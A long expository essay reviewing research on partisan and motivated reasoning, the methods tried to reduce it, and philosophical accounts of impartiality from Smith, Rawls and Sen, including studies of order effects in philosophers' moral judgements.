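If people judge unfairly because they care too little about being right, paying them for accuracy should help. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) asked people whether political news headlines were true. Paying for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mainly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. Paying people to identify headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate. As with payment for survey answers, some of the improvement may have come from people who stopped giving answers they didn't believe just to support their side. Thaler's participants still showed a clear bias when they could win a bonus, so money seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

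Paying people to be accurate also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a headline is true. An experimenter can't pay someone for being right about whether a handgun ban is just.

Making people explain their views to others could work for both kinds of question. In 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people what they thought about affirmative action, defence spending and capital punishment. Those who expected to justify their views to someone whose politics they didn't know thought about the issues in a more complex way and saw more merit in both sides. Those who knew the listener was liberal or conservative tended simply to shift their stated views towards the listener's. In a later experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had committed themselves to a position before they learned they would have to justify it used the extra thought to defend it.

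Ordinary politics seldom provides the conditions in which accountability helps. Someone who expects to explain his view of handguns to his friends already knows what they think, and according to Kahan's theory, that knowledge is the source of his bias. Courts may come closer to providing these conditions. Zenker (2018) lists review by higher courts among the legal system's ways of reducing bias, and because American appeals courts assign cases more or less at random, a trial judge can't be sure which reviewing judges' politics to cater to.

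According to *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, having to justify a choice helps only people who know the best method for the task. Kunda said much the same about accuracy goals in general.

### Affirming people's self-worth

People might also judge an unwelcome argument more fairly if it threatened them less. According to self-affirmation theory, people defend some beliefs because giving them up would damage their sense of being good and capable. Sherman and Cohen (2002) argue that people who have just affirmed another source of self-worth are more likely to accept information they would otherwise find threatening.

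In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Cohen, Aronson and Steele tested whether self-affirmation makes people more open to opposing arguments. The first study involved 72 students with strong views on the death penalty. Some affirmed themselves by writing about times when a trait or value they prized, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. All then read a four-page report, supposedly from a law journal, that argued against their view. The report persuaded the self-affirmed students more, and a second study gave the same result. In a third study, on abortion, self-affirmed participants were more critical of a debater on their own side and less confident in their own position.

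Later work by some of the same researchers suggested that the effect depended on the situation. In *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (2007), Cohen, Sherman and colleagues had patriotic and unpatriotic Americans read a report that blamed US foreign policy for helping create the conditions for the 11 September 2001 attacks. Some participants had just written about living up to an important value, and others about failing to. For half of each group, the experimenter wore an American flag pin. For the rest, she wore a white lab coat and said the study was about rational judgement.

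In three of the four groups, patriots rated the report worse than the others did, and patriotism explained a quarter of the variation in ratings. The difference disappeared only among people who had affirmed themselves and seen the flag. The researchers argue that the flag made people want to protect their national identity, and that affirmation removed this motive. The lab coat didn't make anyone fairer. But the experiment had only about 80 participants, and the key result was barely significant (p = .04). The comparison group had also written about a personal failure, so the experiment can't show whether affirmation reduced bias or a reminder of failure increased it.

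*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, by Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, reports 11 experiments by eight teams, collected after one researcher asked others in 2018 for unpublished studies of self-affirmation in politics, whatever they had found. Three of the teams published their results while the project was under way. The experiments measured factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs, attitudes, ratings of news sources and feelings towards the parties. In theory, affirmation mainly affects people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans, so the researchers compared its effect on them with its effect on everyone else. The pooled difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin from -0.011 to 0.006, which means the two effects differed by at most about one point on a 100-point scale.

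The 11 experiments did not closely replicate the earlier ones, and pooling such different outcomes hides the differences among them. Only some gave people a threatening message to read. Lyons and colleagues accept that they may have left out something the method needs, but they note that the earlier successes came from small samples and depended on conditions that varied from study to study. Affirmation may still work in the exact circumstances of the death penalty experiment, but it does not reliably reduce political bias.

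### Imagining the opposite result

Telling people to be fair does little, as studies by Taber and Lodge and by Edwards and Smith showed. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared such an instruction with a more specific one, again using the conflicting studies of capital punishment from 1979. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

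Instructing people to consider the opposite corrected the bias more than instructing them to be fair. The same was true in a parallel experiment about forming impressions of someone's personality. Materials that brought the opposite possibility to mind also helped, even without an instruction.

The difference makes sense if people have the illusion of objectivity that Kunda described. Someone who already thinks she is being fair sees nothing to change when an experimenter tells her to be fair. Asking her about the opposite result gives her a specific task. If she supports a handgun ban and likes a study showing that crime fell, she has to imagine the same study showing that crime rose. She may then notice that the researchers didn't choose the cities at random, which is a weakness whichever result the study found.

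*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two less admirable reasons her ratings could also become more balanced. People who have both possibilities in mind may split the difference between them, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle. Either response would make them look less biased in the death penalty experiment, where the two studies were about equally good. If one study had been much better, splitting the difference would have made their ratings worse.

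The two 1984 experiments had about 150 participants in total, and nobody appears to have published a large direct replication with political material. Tests of related techniques are moderately encouraging. In *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, Wolfe and Britt assigned 86 people to argue for or against a proposal. Those told to research both sides used significantly more material from the other side in their essays than those who could research as they liked. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested whether considering the opposite reduces a different bias, the influence of a supplier's past ratings on new ones. The technique lowered some inflated ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and had no clear effect on others.

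Imagining that a study had found the opposite result suits questions of fact, as does the stricter method in *Of preferences and priors*, where people rated a study before they knew its result. Neither method fits an argument that a ban would be unjust, because that argument has no result to reverse or hide. The nearest equivalent is to swap the people involved, as in the experiment on Tyrone Payton and Chip Ellsworth, and ask whether the principle still seems right.

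### Making the figures easier to read

People can also misjudge a study because they can't follow it. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 American adults figures from the motivated numeracy experiment on either handgun bans or a skin cream. Some saw the usual table. Others saw two horizontal lines, one for cities with a ban and one for cities without. Red marked the share of cities where crime rose, and green the share where it fell. The lines were the same length, so a reader could compare the shares at a glance.

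The lines raised the share of correct answers from 43 to 56 per cent. People who saw the lines first also did better with the table afterwards, answering 50 per cent correctly, though some of this may have come from practice. But the lines helped no more with handguns than with the skin cream, and they helped about equally whether or not the answer agreed with what people already believed, so they improved accuracy without reducing bias.

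Yu and Opfer, like Stagnaro and colleagues in a larger experiment, did not find that numeracy increased political bias. In an unplanned analysis, however, Yu and Opfer found that more numerate people did better mainly when the figures matched their prior beliefs about guns or the skin cream. Few people can have a political motive for believing that a skin cream causes rashes, so prior belief seems to explain this result better than political loyalty does.

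Even with the lines, people did only slightly better than guessing. The participants came from an online marketplace, and some may have answered carelessly, so the improvement might be larger or smaller among people who wanted to understand the figures. A clear graph is still worth having, but it won't stop readers from judging the graphs they like more leniently.

### Knowing about one's own bias

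People accept that others are biased more readily than they accept that they are biased themselves. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked Stanford students how susceptible they were to eight biases, including self-serving judgements. The students thought they were less susceptible than the average American and than their classmates, a pattern the researchers called the bias blind spot. In another of their studies, students rated themselves on good and bad qualities and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, 63 per cent said that their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said that they had been too modest.

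Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by looking inward, where bias usually leaves no sign. In 2007, Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people who read an article about how little introspection reveals no longer claimed to be less biased than others. Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that intelligence gave no such protection, and that people who did better on tests of thinking had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

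Admitting that one is probably biased is easier than correcting for it. In *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, Ferrari (2026) tested whether a warning about party endorsements would change how people respond to them. The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before judging the results. It covered 798 American adults and eight policies, including a higher minimum wage, taxes on the rich, and electronic filing in government agencies. For some policies, participants learned that one party in Congress supported the proposal and the other opposed it. Some had first read a warning that members of Congress from each party sometimes support policies that many of the party's own voters would reject if they thought carefully.

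| Voters | Position shown | Effect on support, without the warning | How the warning changed that effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Republicans in favour | +30.4 points | -13.8 (from -24.9 to -2.6) |
| Republicans | Democrats in favour | -26.0 points | -4.0 (from -15.1 to 7.2) |
| Democrats | Republicans in favour | -20.2 points | +6.0 (from -0.8 to 12.9) |
| Democrats | Democrats in favour | +5.2 points | +0.5 (from -5.6 to 6.5) |

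The warning weakened the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republican voters by almost half. It may also have weakened the effect on Democratic voters, although that result was only marginally significant. When Democrats in Congress endorsed the policies, the warning had no detectable effect on either group. Support among Democratic voters could not rise much, since 85 per cent of them supported the policies before seeing any endorsement, but this doesn't explain why Republicans kept rejecting what Democrats supported.

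The one clear result is less secure than it looks. Its p-value was .016, but a cautious researcher would multiply that by four to account for the four comparisons, giving .064, just above the usual limit of .05. Only one of the eight policies, taxes on the rich, showed a significant effect on its own. The estimates also imply that a Republican endorsement raised support among Republican voters from 61 to 92 per cent, which seems high for a list that includes higher taxes on the rich, so the exact effect sizes may be unreliable.

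Besides teaching people about themselves, the warning tells them that a party's endorsement is a poor guide to what a policy contains. Someone who had used endorsements only as a shortcut to choosing the best policy should rely on them less after reading it. Participants in both parties became less confident, to a similar degree, that they could tell what a policy was about from its supporters. In his summary, *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, Ferrari suggests that the warning may work where people use the party label as a shortcut and fail where they follow it out of identity. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these two reasons for following the label.

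### Learning one's side late

Experimenters can also prevent a bias by keeping people from knowing which conclusion they want. In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate over a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was seeking $100,000 from a driver, with one person representing each side. Both read the same evidence, predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. They then tried to agree on a sum, and delay cost them money.

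When people knew their role before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Both groups knew their roles and had the same financial interests when they answered, so the difference must have come from how they read the evidence. Little and Nunnari's participants likewise moved further towards their assigned side when they knew it before reading the material.

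The bias affected people's answers to both a question of fact (what the judge would award) and a question of value (what would be fair). It probably affects real lawyers too, since Spamann (2024) cites evidence that lawyers' predictions about their cases lean towards their own side. But lawyers may choose cases they already believe in, so the experiments, which assign people to a side, are better evidence that the role itself causes the bias.

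In 1997, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff tested other remedies on people who already knew their role. When each person was asked to list the weaknesses of their own case, failures to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent, in a sample of about 50 pairs. This exercise is similar to considering the opposite, which suggests that the method can help people judge what is fair as well as evaluate scientific studies. Reading about self-serving bias did not help. People who read about it expected their opponents to be biased but made no allowance for their own bias, much as Pronin's work would predict.

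Most people already have a political side when they hear an argument, but they can imagine not having one. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) asked people to imagine that they were equally likely to be anyone affected by a decision. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would choose fair principles for society if they did not know their own place in it, a condition he called the "veil of ignorance".

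One experiment used the dilemma of whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want to happen. Pushing the man would then give them a five in six chance of living, compared with one in six otherwise. Over a third of these participants later judged pushing the man morally acceptable in the original case, compared with about a quarter of those who had not done the exercise. The exercise had similar effects on decisions about hospital care, self-driving cars and a donation to charity.

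These are value judgements, and the results show that a change of perspective can affect people's values. It is harder to say whether the participants became fairer. The exercise led them towards saving the greater number, and someone who thinks it is wrong to use one person to save others would not see this as removing a bias. The participants also had no personal stake in most of the decisions, so they had little self-interest to correct.

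A further experiment by Huang and colleagues in 2021 comes closer to testing for self-interest. During the Covid pandemic, they asked people whether a hospital should give its last ventilator to an older patient or a younger one. Older participants were less inclined than younger ones to favour the younger patient, and imagining that they might be either patient reduced this difference. Someone arguing over voting rules could similarly ask what she would think if she didn't know which party the rules would favour. But none of these experiments concerned party loyalty, so they don't show whether partisans can do this honestly.

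### Deliberation

In a deliberative poll, the organisers invite a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts from different sides. They ask participants the same policy questions before and after. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the method in the late 1980s.

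In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend spent discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Opinions on many of the most divisive proposals moved closer together. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Support among Democrats for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Participants also felt more warmly towards the other party. A control group that answered the same questions without attending changed much less.

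Changes of 40 points are far larger than those in most of the experiments above, and both parties moved toward each other's positions. But people can do this without judging their opponents' arguments more fairly. The poll measured opinions about policies, which depend on both facts and values. A Democrat might abandon the savings bond because she has learned what it would cost, without changing her values or becoming less biased. The people who agreed to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may also have been unusually willing to listen.

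The control group had neither the briefing materials nor the discussion, so comparing it with the participants shows only the effect of the whole event. In an earlier deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, Cynthia Farrar and colleagues randomly varied which of two local issues each group discussed first, and measured opinions between the two discussions. Discussion had more effect on opinions about sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about, than on opinions about expanding the airport, which most people had already formed. In a small Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that jurors changed their minds more while learning about the issue than during the formal discussion that followed.

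Information can have an effect without any discussion. *Can Information Decrease Political Polarization?* reports that details from the US taxpayer receipt, which shows how the government spends people's taxes, could bring liberals and conservatives closer together. If good briefing materials produce most of the effect, organisers could reach millions of people for a fraction of the cost of a weekend event in Texas. But people at home can ignore the materials or read only the side they like, whereas someone who expects to discuss them the next day with strangers whose politics they don't know has a reason to read both sides. Discussion might therefore matter even if nobody changes their mind during it.

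*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports an experiment with about 3,270 people in Britain and the United States. With the help of language models, it separately varied who made a counterargument and whether the argument relied on evidence or emotion, showed respect, and signalled a willingness to compromise. People ended up less polarized, both in their opinions and in their feelings towards the parties, when the counterargument came from a member of their own party than when it came from an opponent or someone with no party. This result became weaker after a correction for the number of tests, and no other feature affected polarization. At a deliberative poll, Republicans and Democrats also hear members of their own party express doubts, which may account for some of the movement that organisers credit to meeting the other side.

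## Whether people can reason impartially about values

Deliberation and imagining oneself in other people's places can both change people's views about values. Whether either makes people fairer depends on what counts as a fair judgement, which is harder to define for values than for facts.

### The missing benchmark

Researchers can measure bias about facts because they can compare people's answers with a known benchmark. Kahan and colleagues' table had a correct reading, and Thaler's messages had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Researchers have no agreed benchmark for the claim that a handgun ban would be unjust. Moral realists think such claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, but they disagree about which ones are true. Other philosophers think there is no fact to get right.

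People's prior commitments may also be legitimate premises. Suppose someone argues that the state should pass any law that saves lives, that a handgun ban would save lives, and that the state should therefore pass one. A woman who cares deeply about liberty accepts that the ban would save lives but rejects the principle because it would justify the ban. People often test a principle by looking at its consequences. Most would reject "always do whatever saves the most lives" once they saw that it allows a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. Her rejection has the same form. It looks like motivated reasoning, but no measurement shows whether it is an excuse or a considered judgement.

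Desire and belief are also harder to separate than they were in Celniker and Ditto's experiments. Someone who thinks a ban would be just will normally want one, and wanting it may be part of thinking it just. Some motives are still separate from beliefs about justice. A gun dealer who fears for his income, for example, has a reason to call the ban unjust that he wouldn't offer in a debate about justice. People can also judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises without deciding whether the premises are right.

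### Smith's spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith described impartiality as a way of looking at oneself. According to Smith, a person who examines his own conduct divides himself into a judge and the person judged, and imagines how a fair observer with no stake in the matter would see what he did. He approves of his conduct if that observer could share the feelings and motives behind it, and condemns it otherwise. Smith thought people learn to do this from the reactions of those around them, which he compared to a mirror. Without those reactions, someone who grew up alone would no more think about the merits of his character than about the beauty of his face.

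A man who wants the city to ban a rival group's march could ask whether a stranger to both groups would share his anger. But he decides what this imagined stranger knows. If he leaves out that his own group blocked the same streets last year, the stranger will probably agree with him. In a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and our Propensity to Deceive*, Adam Smith observes that people often deliberately look away from whatever might make them judge themselves badly.

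The people whose reactions we use to judge our own conduct may also share a prejudice. Adam Smith discussed the ancient Greek practice of abandoning unwanted infants, which was so customary that even philosophers defended it. A Greek father who imagined how an impartial spectator would judge the practice might well have concluded that the spectator would approve.

### Rawls's veil and reflective equilibrium

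In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance". Their situation makes them impartial because they don't know their own class, sex, talents, religion or idea of a good life, and so can't favour themselves. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would then accept social and economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the arrangement did as much as possible for the worst off.

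The imagined choosers don't know their own interests, but the person imagining them knows hers and has to decide how they think about risk. Suppose they must choose between two societies of 100 people, with well-being measured in a common unit.

| Society | Well-being of 90 people | Well-being of the other 10 | Average | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 92 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 69 | 60 |

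The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the society with the higher average, here society A. Rawls thought that people who had no idea of the odds would guard against the worst outcome and choose B. Someone who dislikes redistribution can find Harsanyi's argument more convincing, while someone who favours it can prefer Rawls's, and both can say they reached their answer from behind the veil of ignorance.

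Rawls thought the design of the veil of ignorance should itself fit people's considered judgements, so he did not treat the veil as the final authority. He called the method for achieving this fit reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to explain them. When they conflict, she revises one or the other, with no judgement exempt, until they all fit together.

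The method doesn't determine which judgement she should give up. Suppose she believes that the state may not restrict everyone's freedom because a few people abuse it, and also that it may ban handguns because a few owners commit murder. She can drop either belief, or she can keep the ban by narrowing the principle to important freedoms, such as worship, and saying that owning a handgun isn't one of them. An opponent who thinks gun ownership is an important freedom will keep the principle and reject the ban. Both reach consistent views by revising whatever they care about least.

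That may be what they should do, if the beliefs they care about most are also the ones they have most reason to hold. As a safeguard, Rawls set aside judgements people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. But each person has to recognise these influences in herself, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that people do this poorly.

### Sen's distant voices

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects that Rawls's choosers all belong to the society whose rules they choose. He calls this closed impartiality. If everyone in a society shares a prejudice, swapping places within it won't expose the prejudice. The society's rules may also harm foreigners, who have no part in the choice. In *Adam Smith and the contemporary world* (2010), Sen argues that Smith's spectator allows a more open impartiality, because the spectator can come from anywhere. In *The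 Boundaries of Justice*, he also opposes the view that questions of justice arise only within a single state.

Elmore (2025) disputes this contrast in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, arguing that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for outside perspectives. But even if Sen is right about Rawls, a motivated reasoner can choose which outsiders to hear. An American who supports a handgun ban can ask what people think in Britain, which bans most handguns, while an opponent can ask people in Switzerland, where many keep guns at home. Taber and Lodge's students favoured their own side when choosing among a few American organisations, and a wider choice of sources would have made that easier.

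Sen's account also leaves open how hearing the views of distant people would change anyone's mind. In *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, Bréban and Gilardone (2020) argue that Smith can fill this gap because he explains how the reactions of real people gradually shape the spectator that each person imagines. On that view, a person who has lived among strangers should imagine a better spectator than someone who has only read about them.

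### What researchers can test

Researchers can test whether someone's verdict depends on things she considers irrelevant, without knowing which verdict is right. They change one of those things, keep the rest of the case the same and see whether her verdict changes. They can change who benefits, as Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues did when they changed the name of the man to be sacrificed in a moral dilemma. They can also present the same cases in a different order, or describe the same outcome in different words. People can apply the first test to themselves. For example, someone who defends a president's right to govern by decree can ask whether she would defend it for a president of the other party.

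If her verdict changes, at least one of her answers depended on something she would not defend as a reason, but the test doesn't show which answer to keep. Passing it also proves little about whether a view is right. A man who thinks only landowners should vote, whichever party they support, passes easily. The tests require people to agree on what is irrelevant, and they sometimes disagree about that for moral reasons.

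Most experiments show each person only one version, so they can reveal inconsistency in a group but not in any particular member. They still allow a minimum estimate of how many people's answers depend on the version they see. Suppose 45 per cent of one randomly assigned group call two acts equally bad, and only 24 per cent of the other group do. Then, apart from chance variation, at least 21 in every 100 people would have answered differently in the other group. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

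### Testing philosophers

Philosophers should do well on such tests, since many of them compare moral cases for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral dilemmas, in different orders, to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. One pair came from the trolley problem. In Push, someone shoves a man in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five.

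Among philosophers who saw Push first, 73 per cent rated the two acts the same, compared with 54 per cent of those who saw Switch first. The order also seemed to affect which principles they endorsed. They later answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This doctrine justifies judging Push more harshly than Switch. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. Some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit verdicts that depended on the order of the questions.

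Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half the participants read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Some participants saw a case called Drop instead of Push. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a man into the boxcar's path without touching him.

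| Participants and cases | Rated both cases the same, Switch first | Rated both cases the same, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The order of the cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, though one analysis weakly suggested a smaller effect for philosophers (p = .08). The effect looked largest among professors who specialised in ethics, but that comparison included only 99 of them, and their difference from other philosophers could be due to chance. Instructions to reflect doubled the typical time people spent on the first case, from 49 to 98 seconds, but did not reduce the effect.

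Order mainly affected ratings of Switch. On a scale where 7 meant extremely bad, people rated it 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while the ratings for Push were 5.5 and 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes the same pattern in earlier research, in which verdicts shifted only for acts that people normally accept, and only right after they considered an act that they normally reject. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may judge Switch more harshly to be consistent. If so, she is roughly following the method of reflective equilibrium, and the result depends on which case she judged first.

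One objection is that people may learn something from the first case that properly affects their view of the second. This is plausible for beginners but less so for philosophers, 77 per cent of whom already knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion showed order effects as large as the others did.

The wording of a choice had an even greater influence. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200. Another had a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saved nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. In scenarios of this kind, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when the same options were described by how many would die. The figures for other academics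 were 43 and 83 per cent. By the reasoning above, at least 47 in every 100 philosophers would have chosen differently if they had read the other description.

Some participants may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better under that description than under the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this because the wording had less influence on answers to the second scenario people read, when many seem to have repeated the kind of answer they had just given.

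The most worrying result from 2012 did not reappear in 2015, when 59 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, as did 62 per cent of those who saw it second. But which case philosophers had seen did affect their answers about another principle. When asked to compare harming someone face to face with harming someone less personally, 32 per cent of those who had seen Drop said the personal way was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen Push. The evidence that philosophers adjust their principles to fit earlier verdicts is therefore mixed, though there is strong evidence that their verdicts are unstable.

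Judgments that change with the order of trolley cases aren't necessarily motivated, because nobody has a wish that depends on which case comes first. A closer test of motivated reasoning is whether people judge an act differently when it is their own. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers did, to about the same extent as other people but in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found no clear sign of such a difference in ethicists or laypeople and concluded that the effect probably doesn't exist.

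Their study tested four other effects. In one case, a man can draw a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Only laypeople's answers clearly depended on whether they were asked if he should save the five or if he should do something that kills the fisherman. Ethicists were clearly affected only by the disease-type wording. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure the ethicists' advantages were, Wiegmann answered that their advantage on the disease-type scenario would survive a correction for the number of tests, but their advantage on the shark case would not. Across all five effects, ethicists shifted less on average than laypeople, but the difference was not significant.

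Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of ethics by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on considering them in the right setting. A philosopher writing a book compares dozens of cases over several years and hears objections, whereas a questionnaire measures her first reactions, which she might later revise. This is a good reason not to dismiss her conclusions because her first reactions were biased, but it doesn't show that revising them removes the bias.

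Some errors in moral judgement may be checkable against facts. The thesis *The Non-Moral Basis of Cognitive Biases of Moral Intuitions* argues that many biases in moral intuition come from biased judgements about non-moral matters, and that people could remove them by correcting those judgements. For example, someone who misreads how many people a programme will save has made a factual mistake that an experimenter can point out. Correcting such mistakes can't help two people who agree on every fact but still disagree about what is just.

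### Motive and opportunity

Because moral verdicts are unstable, people's wishes can influence them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that this often happens. In their example, Dana buys a newspaper and receives a $20 note in her change instead of a $1 note. She tells herself that the seller should be more careful, that he sold her wet newspapers last week and that everybody keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Her wish to keep it makes her favour the conclusion that keeping it is fine, and then lowers her standards for accepting reasons, but she never gives the wish as a reason.

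Two questions may help identify motivated reasoning. Would the person have kept her view if the reasons she gives had not been available? Would she have found those reasons good enough if she had not wanted the conclusion? Neither question is decisive, since even a biased person sometimes finds a good argument.

In a blog post, Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) compare rationalization to crime, which also needs a motive and an opportunity. The motive is that people care about moral questions, such as what they owe to the poor, and have a stake in the answers. The opportunity arises because there is no simple outside check and an argument requires many separate judgements. A person has to decide how plausible each premise is, which comparisons are relevant, whose opinion counts and which objections are serious.

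Small biases in judging an argument's premises can add up. Suppose an argument needs six independent premises. An impartial reader who is 85 per cent confident in each should be about 38 per cent confident that all six are true. A reader who likes the conclusion and is 95 per cent confident in each will be about 74 per cent confident. The two readers will disagree about whether the argument probably succeeds, even though none of their judgements about individual premises looks unreasonable.

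Schwitzgebel and Ellis see little reason to think that philosophers are immune to motivated reasoning. They point to Immanuel Kant, who argued that women and servants should not vote, and that the law does not protect children born outside marriage. They think the prejudices of his time probably shaped these arguments, though they admit this is speculation. They also describe a study by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust in which the correlation between professors' stated moral opinions and their behaviour was low to moderate, and about the same for ethicists as for others. Ethicists therefore seem no more likely than other professors to live up to their principles, or to adjust their principles to suit how they live.

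One counterexample is the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, which has persuaded some philosophers who would presumably have preferred to keep their money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that people sometimes follow an argument against their wishes, and that someone who first held a view for bad reasons may later find good ones.

### What moral argument can do

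The most pessimistic view is that people use moral argument mostly to defend verdicts they have already reached. Haidt's model comes close to this, and Nietzsche said much the same of philosophers, calling them advocates who resent the name. People readily switch principles and defend answers they never gave, which supports this view. The people Singer's arguments converted are evidence against it, as are the ten students in Royzman and colleagues' study who approved of Julie and Mark's behaviour because their own principle required it. The evidence shows that people can easily invent reasons, but not how often reasons change their minds.

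A more hopeful view is that criticism by others slowly corrects individuals' mistakes. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this when people disagree, even if no one is impartial. Suppose a critic who likes a conclusion has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a weak premise, and a critic who dislikes it has a 30 per cent chance. If they all read independently, ten friendly critics have a 40 per cent chance of catching it, while five friendly and five hostile critics have an 87 per cent chance. Schwitzgebel and Ellis likewise recommend a wider range of voices in philosophy, because they doubt that a community will reject bad arguments when its members are all biased in the same direction.

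Few philosophers now defend Kant's views on women and servants. This may be an example of this correction, or philosophers might have absorbed the prejudices of a later period. We can call the change a correction only if we assume that the later view is better. Most readers will be sure that it is, but they have no independent benchmark to prove it to someone who disagrees.

Others look for impartiality in procedures. When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the division is fair even if both are greedy. Courts and elections work on a similar principle, but people can be biased about which procedure to use. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters want a handgun ban, 35 want a licensing scheme, and 25 want no new law but prefer licensing to a ban. The ban wins if the option with the most votes is chosen, but licensing wins by 60 votes to 40 if the top two options go to a run-off. Each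 side can sincerely think the rule that helps it is fairer. Agreeing on the rule before anyone knows which side it will help reduces this problem, and is perhaps the closest thing in politics to a veil of ignorance.

Some philosophers reject full impartiality even as an ideal. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man has "one thought too many" if he first checks whether morality permits him to favour her. Loyalty to a friend, a family or a country may be part of a good life, and someone who set aside every commitment would have no basis for judgement. Rasmussen and Den Uyl object to Sen on related grounds, arguing that he confuses impartiality with ethical objectivity, which are different because an impartial view can still be wrong.

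An impartial judge can have values, but that doesn't excuse every kind of favouritism. A father can put his own children first and still be impartial about the rule he follows, as long as he accepts that other fathers may do the same. If he thinks that only he may favour his children, he isn't being impartial, because he rejects the same rule when it benefits someone else. Similarly, a voter can fight for her party while granting the other party the same rights.

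### The sceptics' own reasoning

The case for scepticism about moral and philosophical reasoning is itself a philosophical argument, and the people who make it have a stake in it. Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit in a note that their paper offers many of the same opportunities for rationalization that they find in other people's work.

Some of their readings of the evidence do favour their conclusion. They cite two studies as showing that philosophers were at least as likely as others to choose principles that fit their manipulated verdicts, although the second study had failed to repeat the main finding. They conclude from the study of ethicists' behaviour that all the groups rationalized at about the same rate, but that study measured how well opinions matched conduct, and the two can match without rationalization. They also cite Kahan's work to suggest that careful reasoners may be more biased,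 but later experiments have mostly not supported this.

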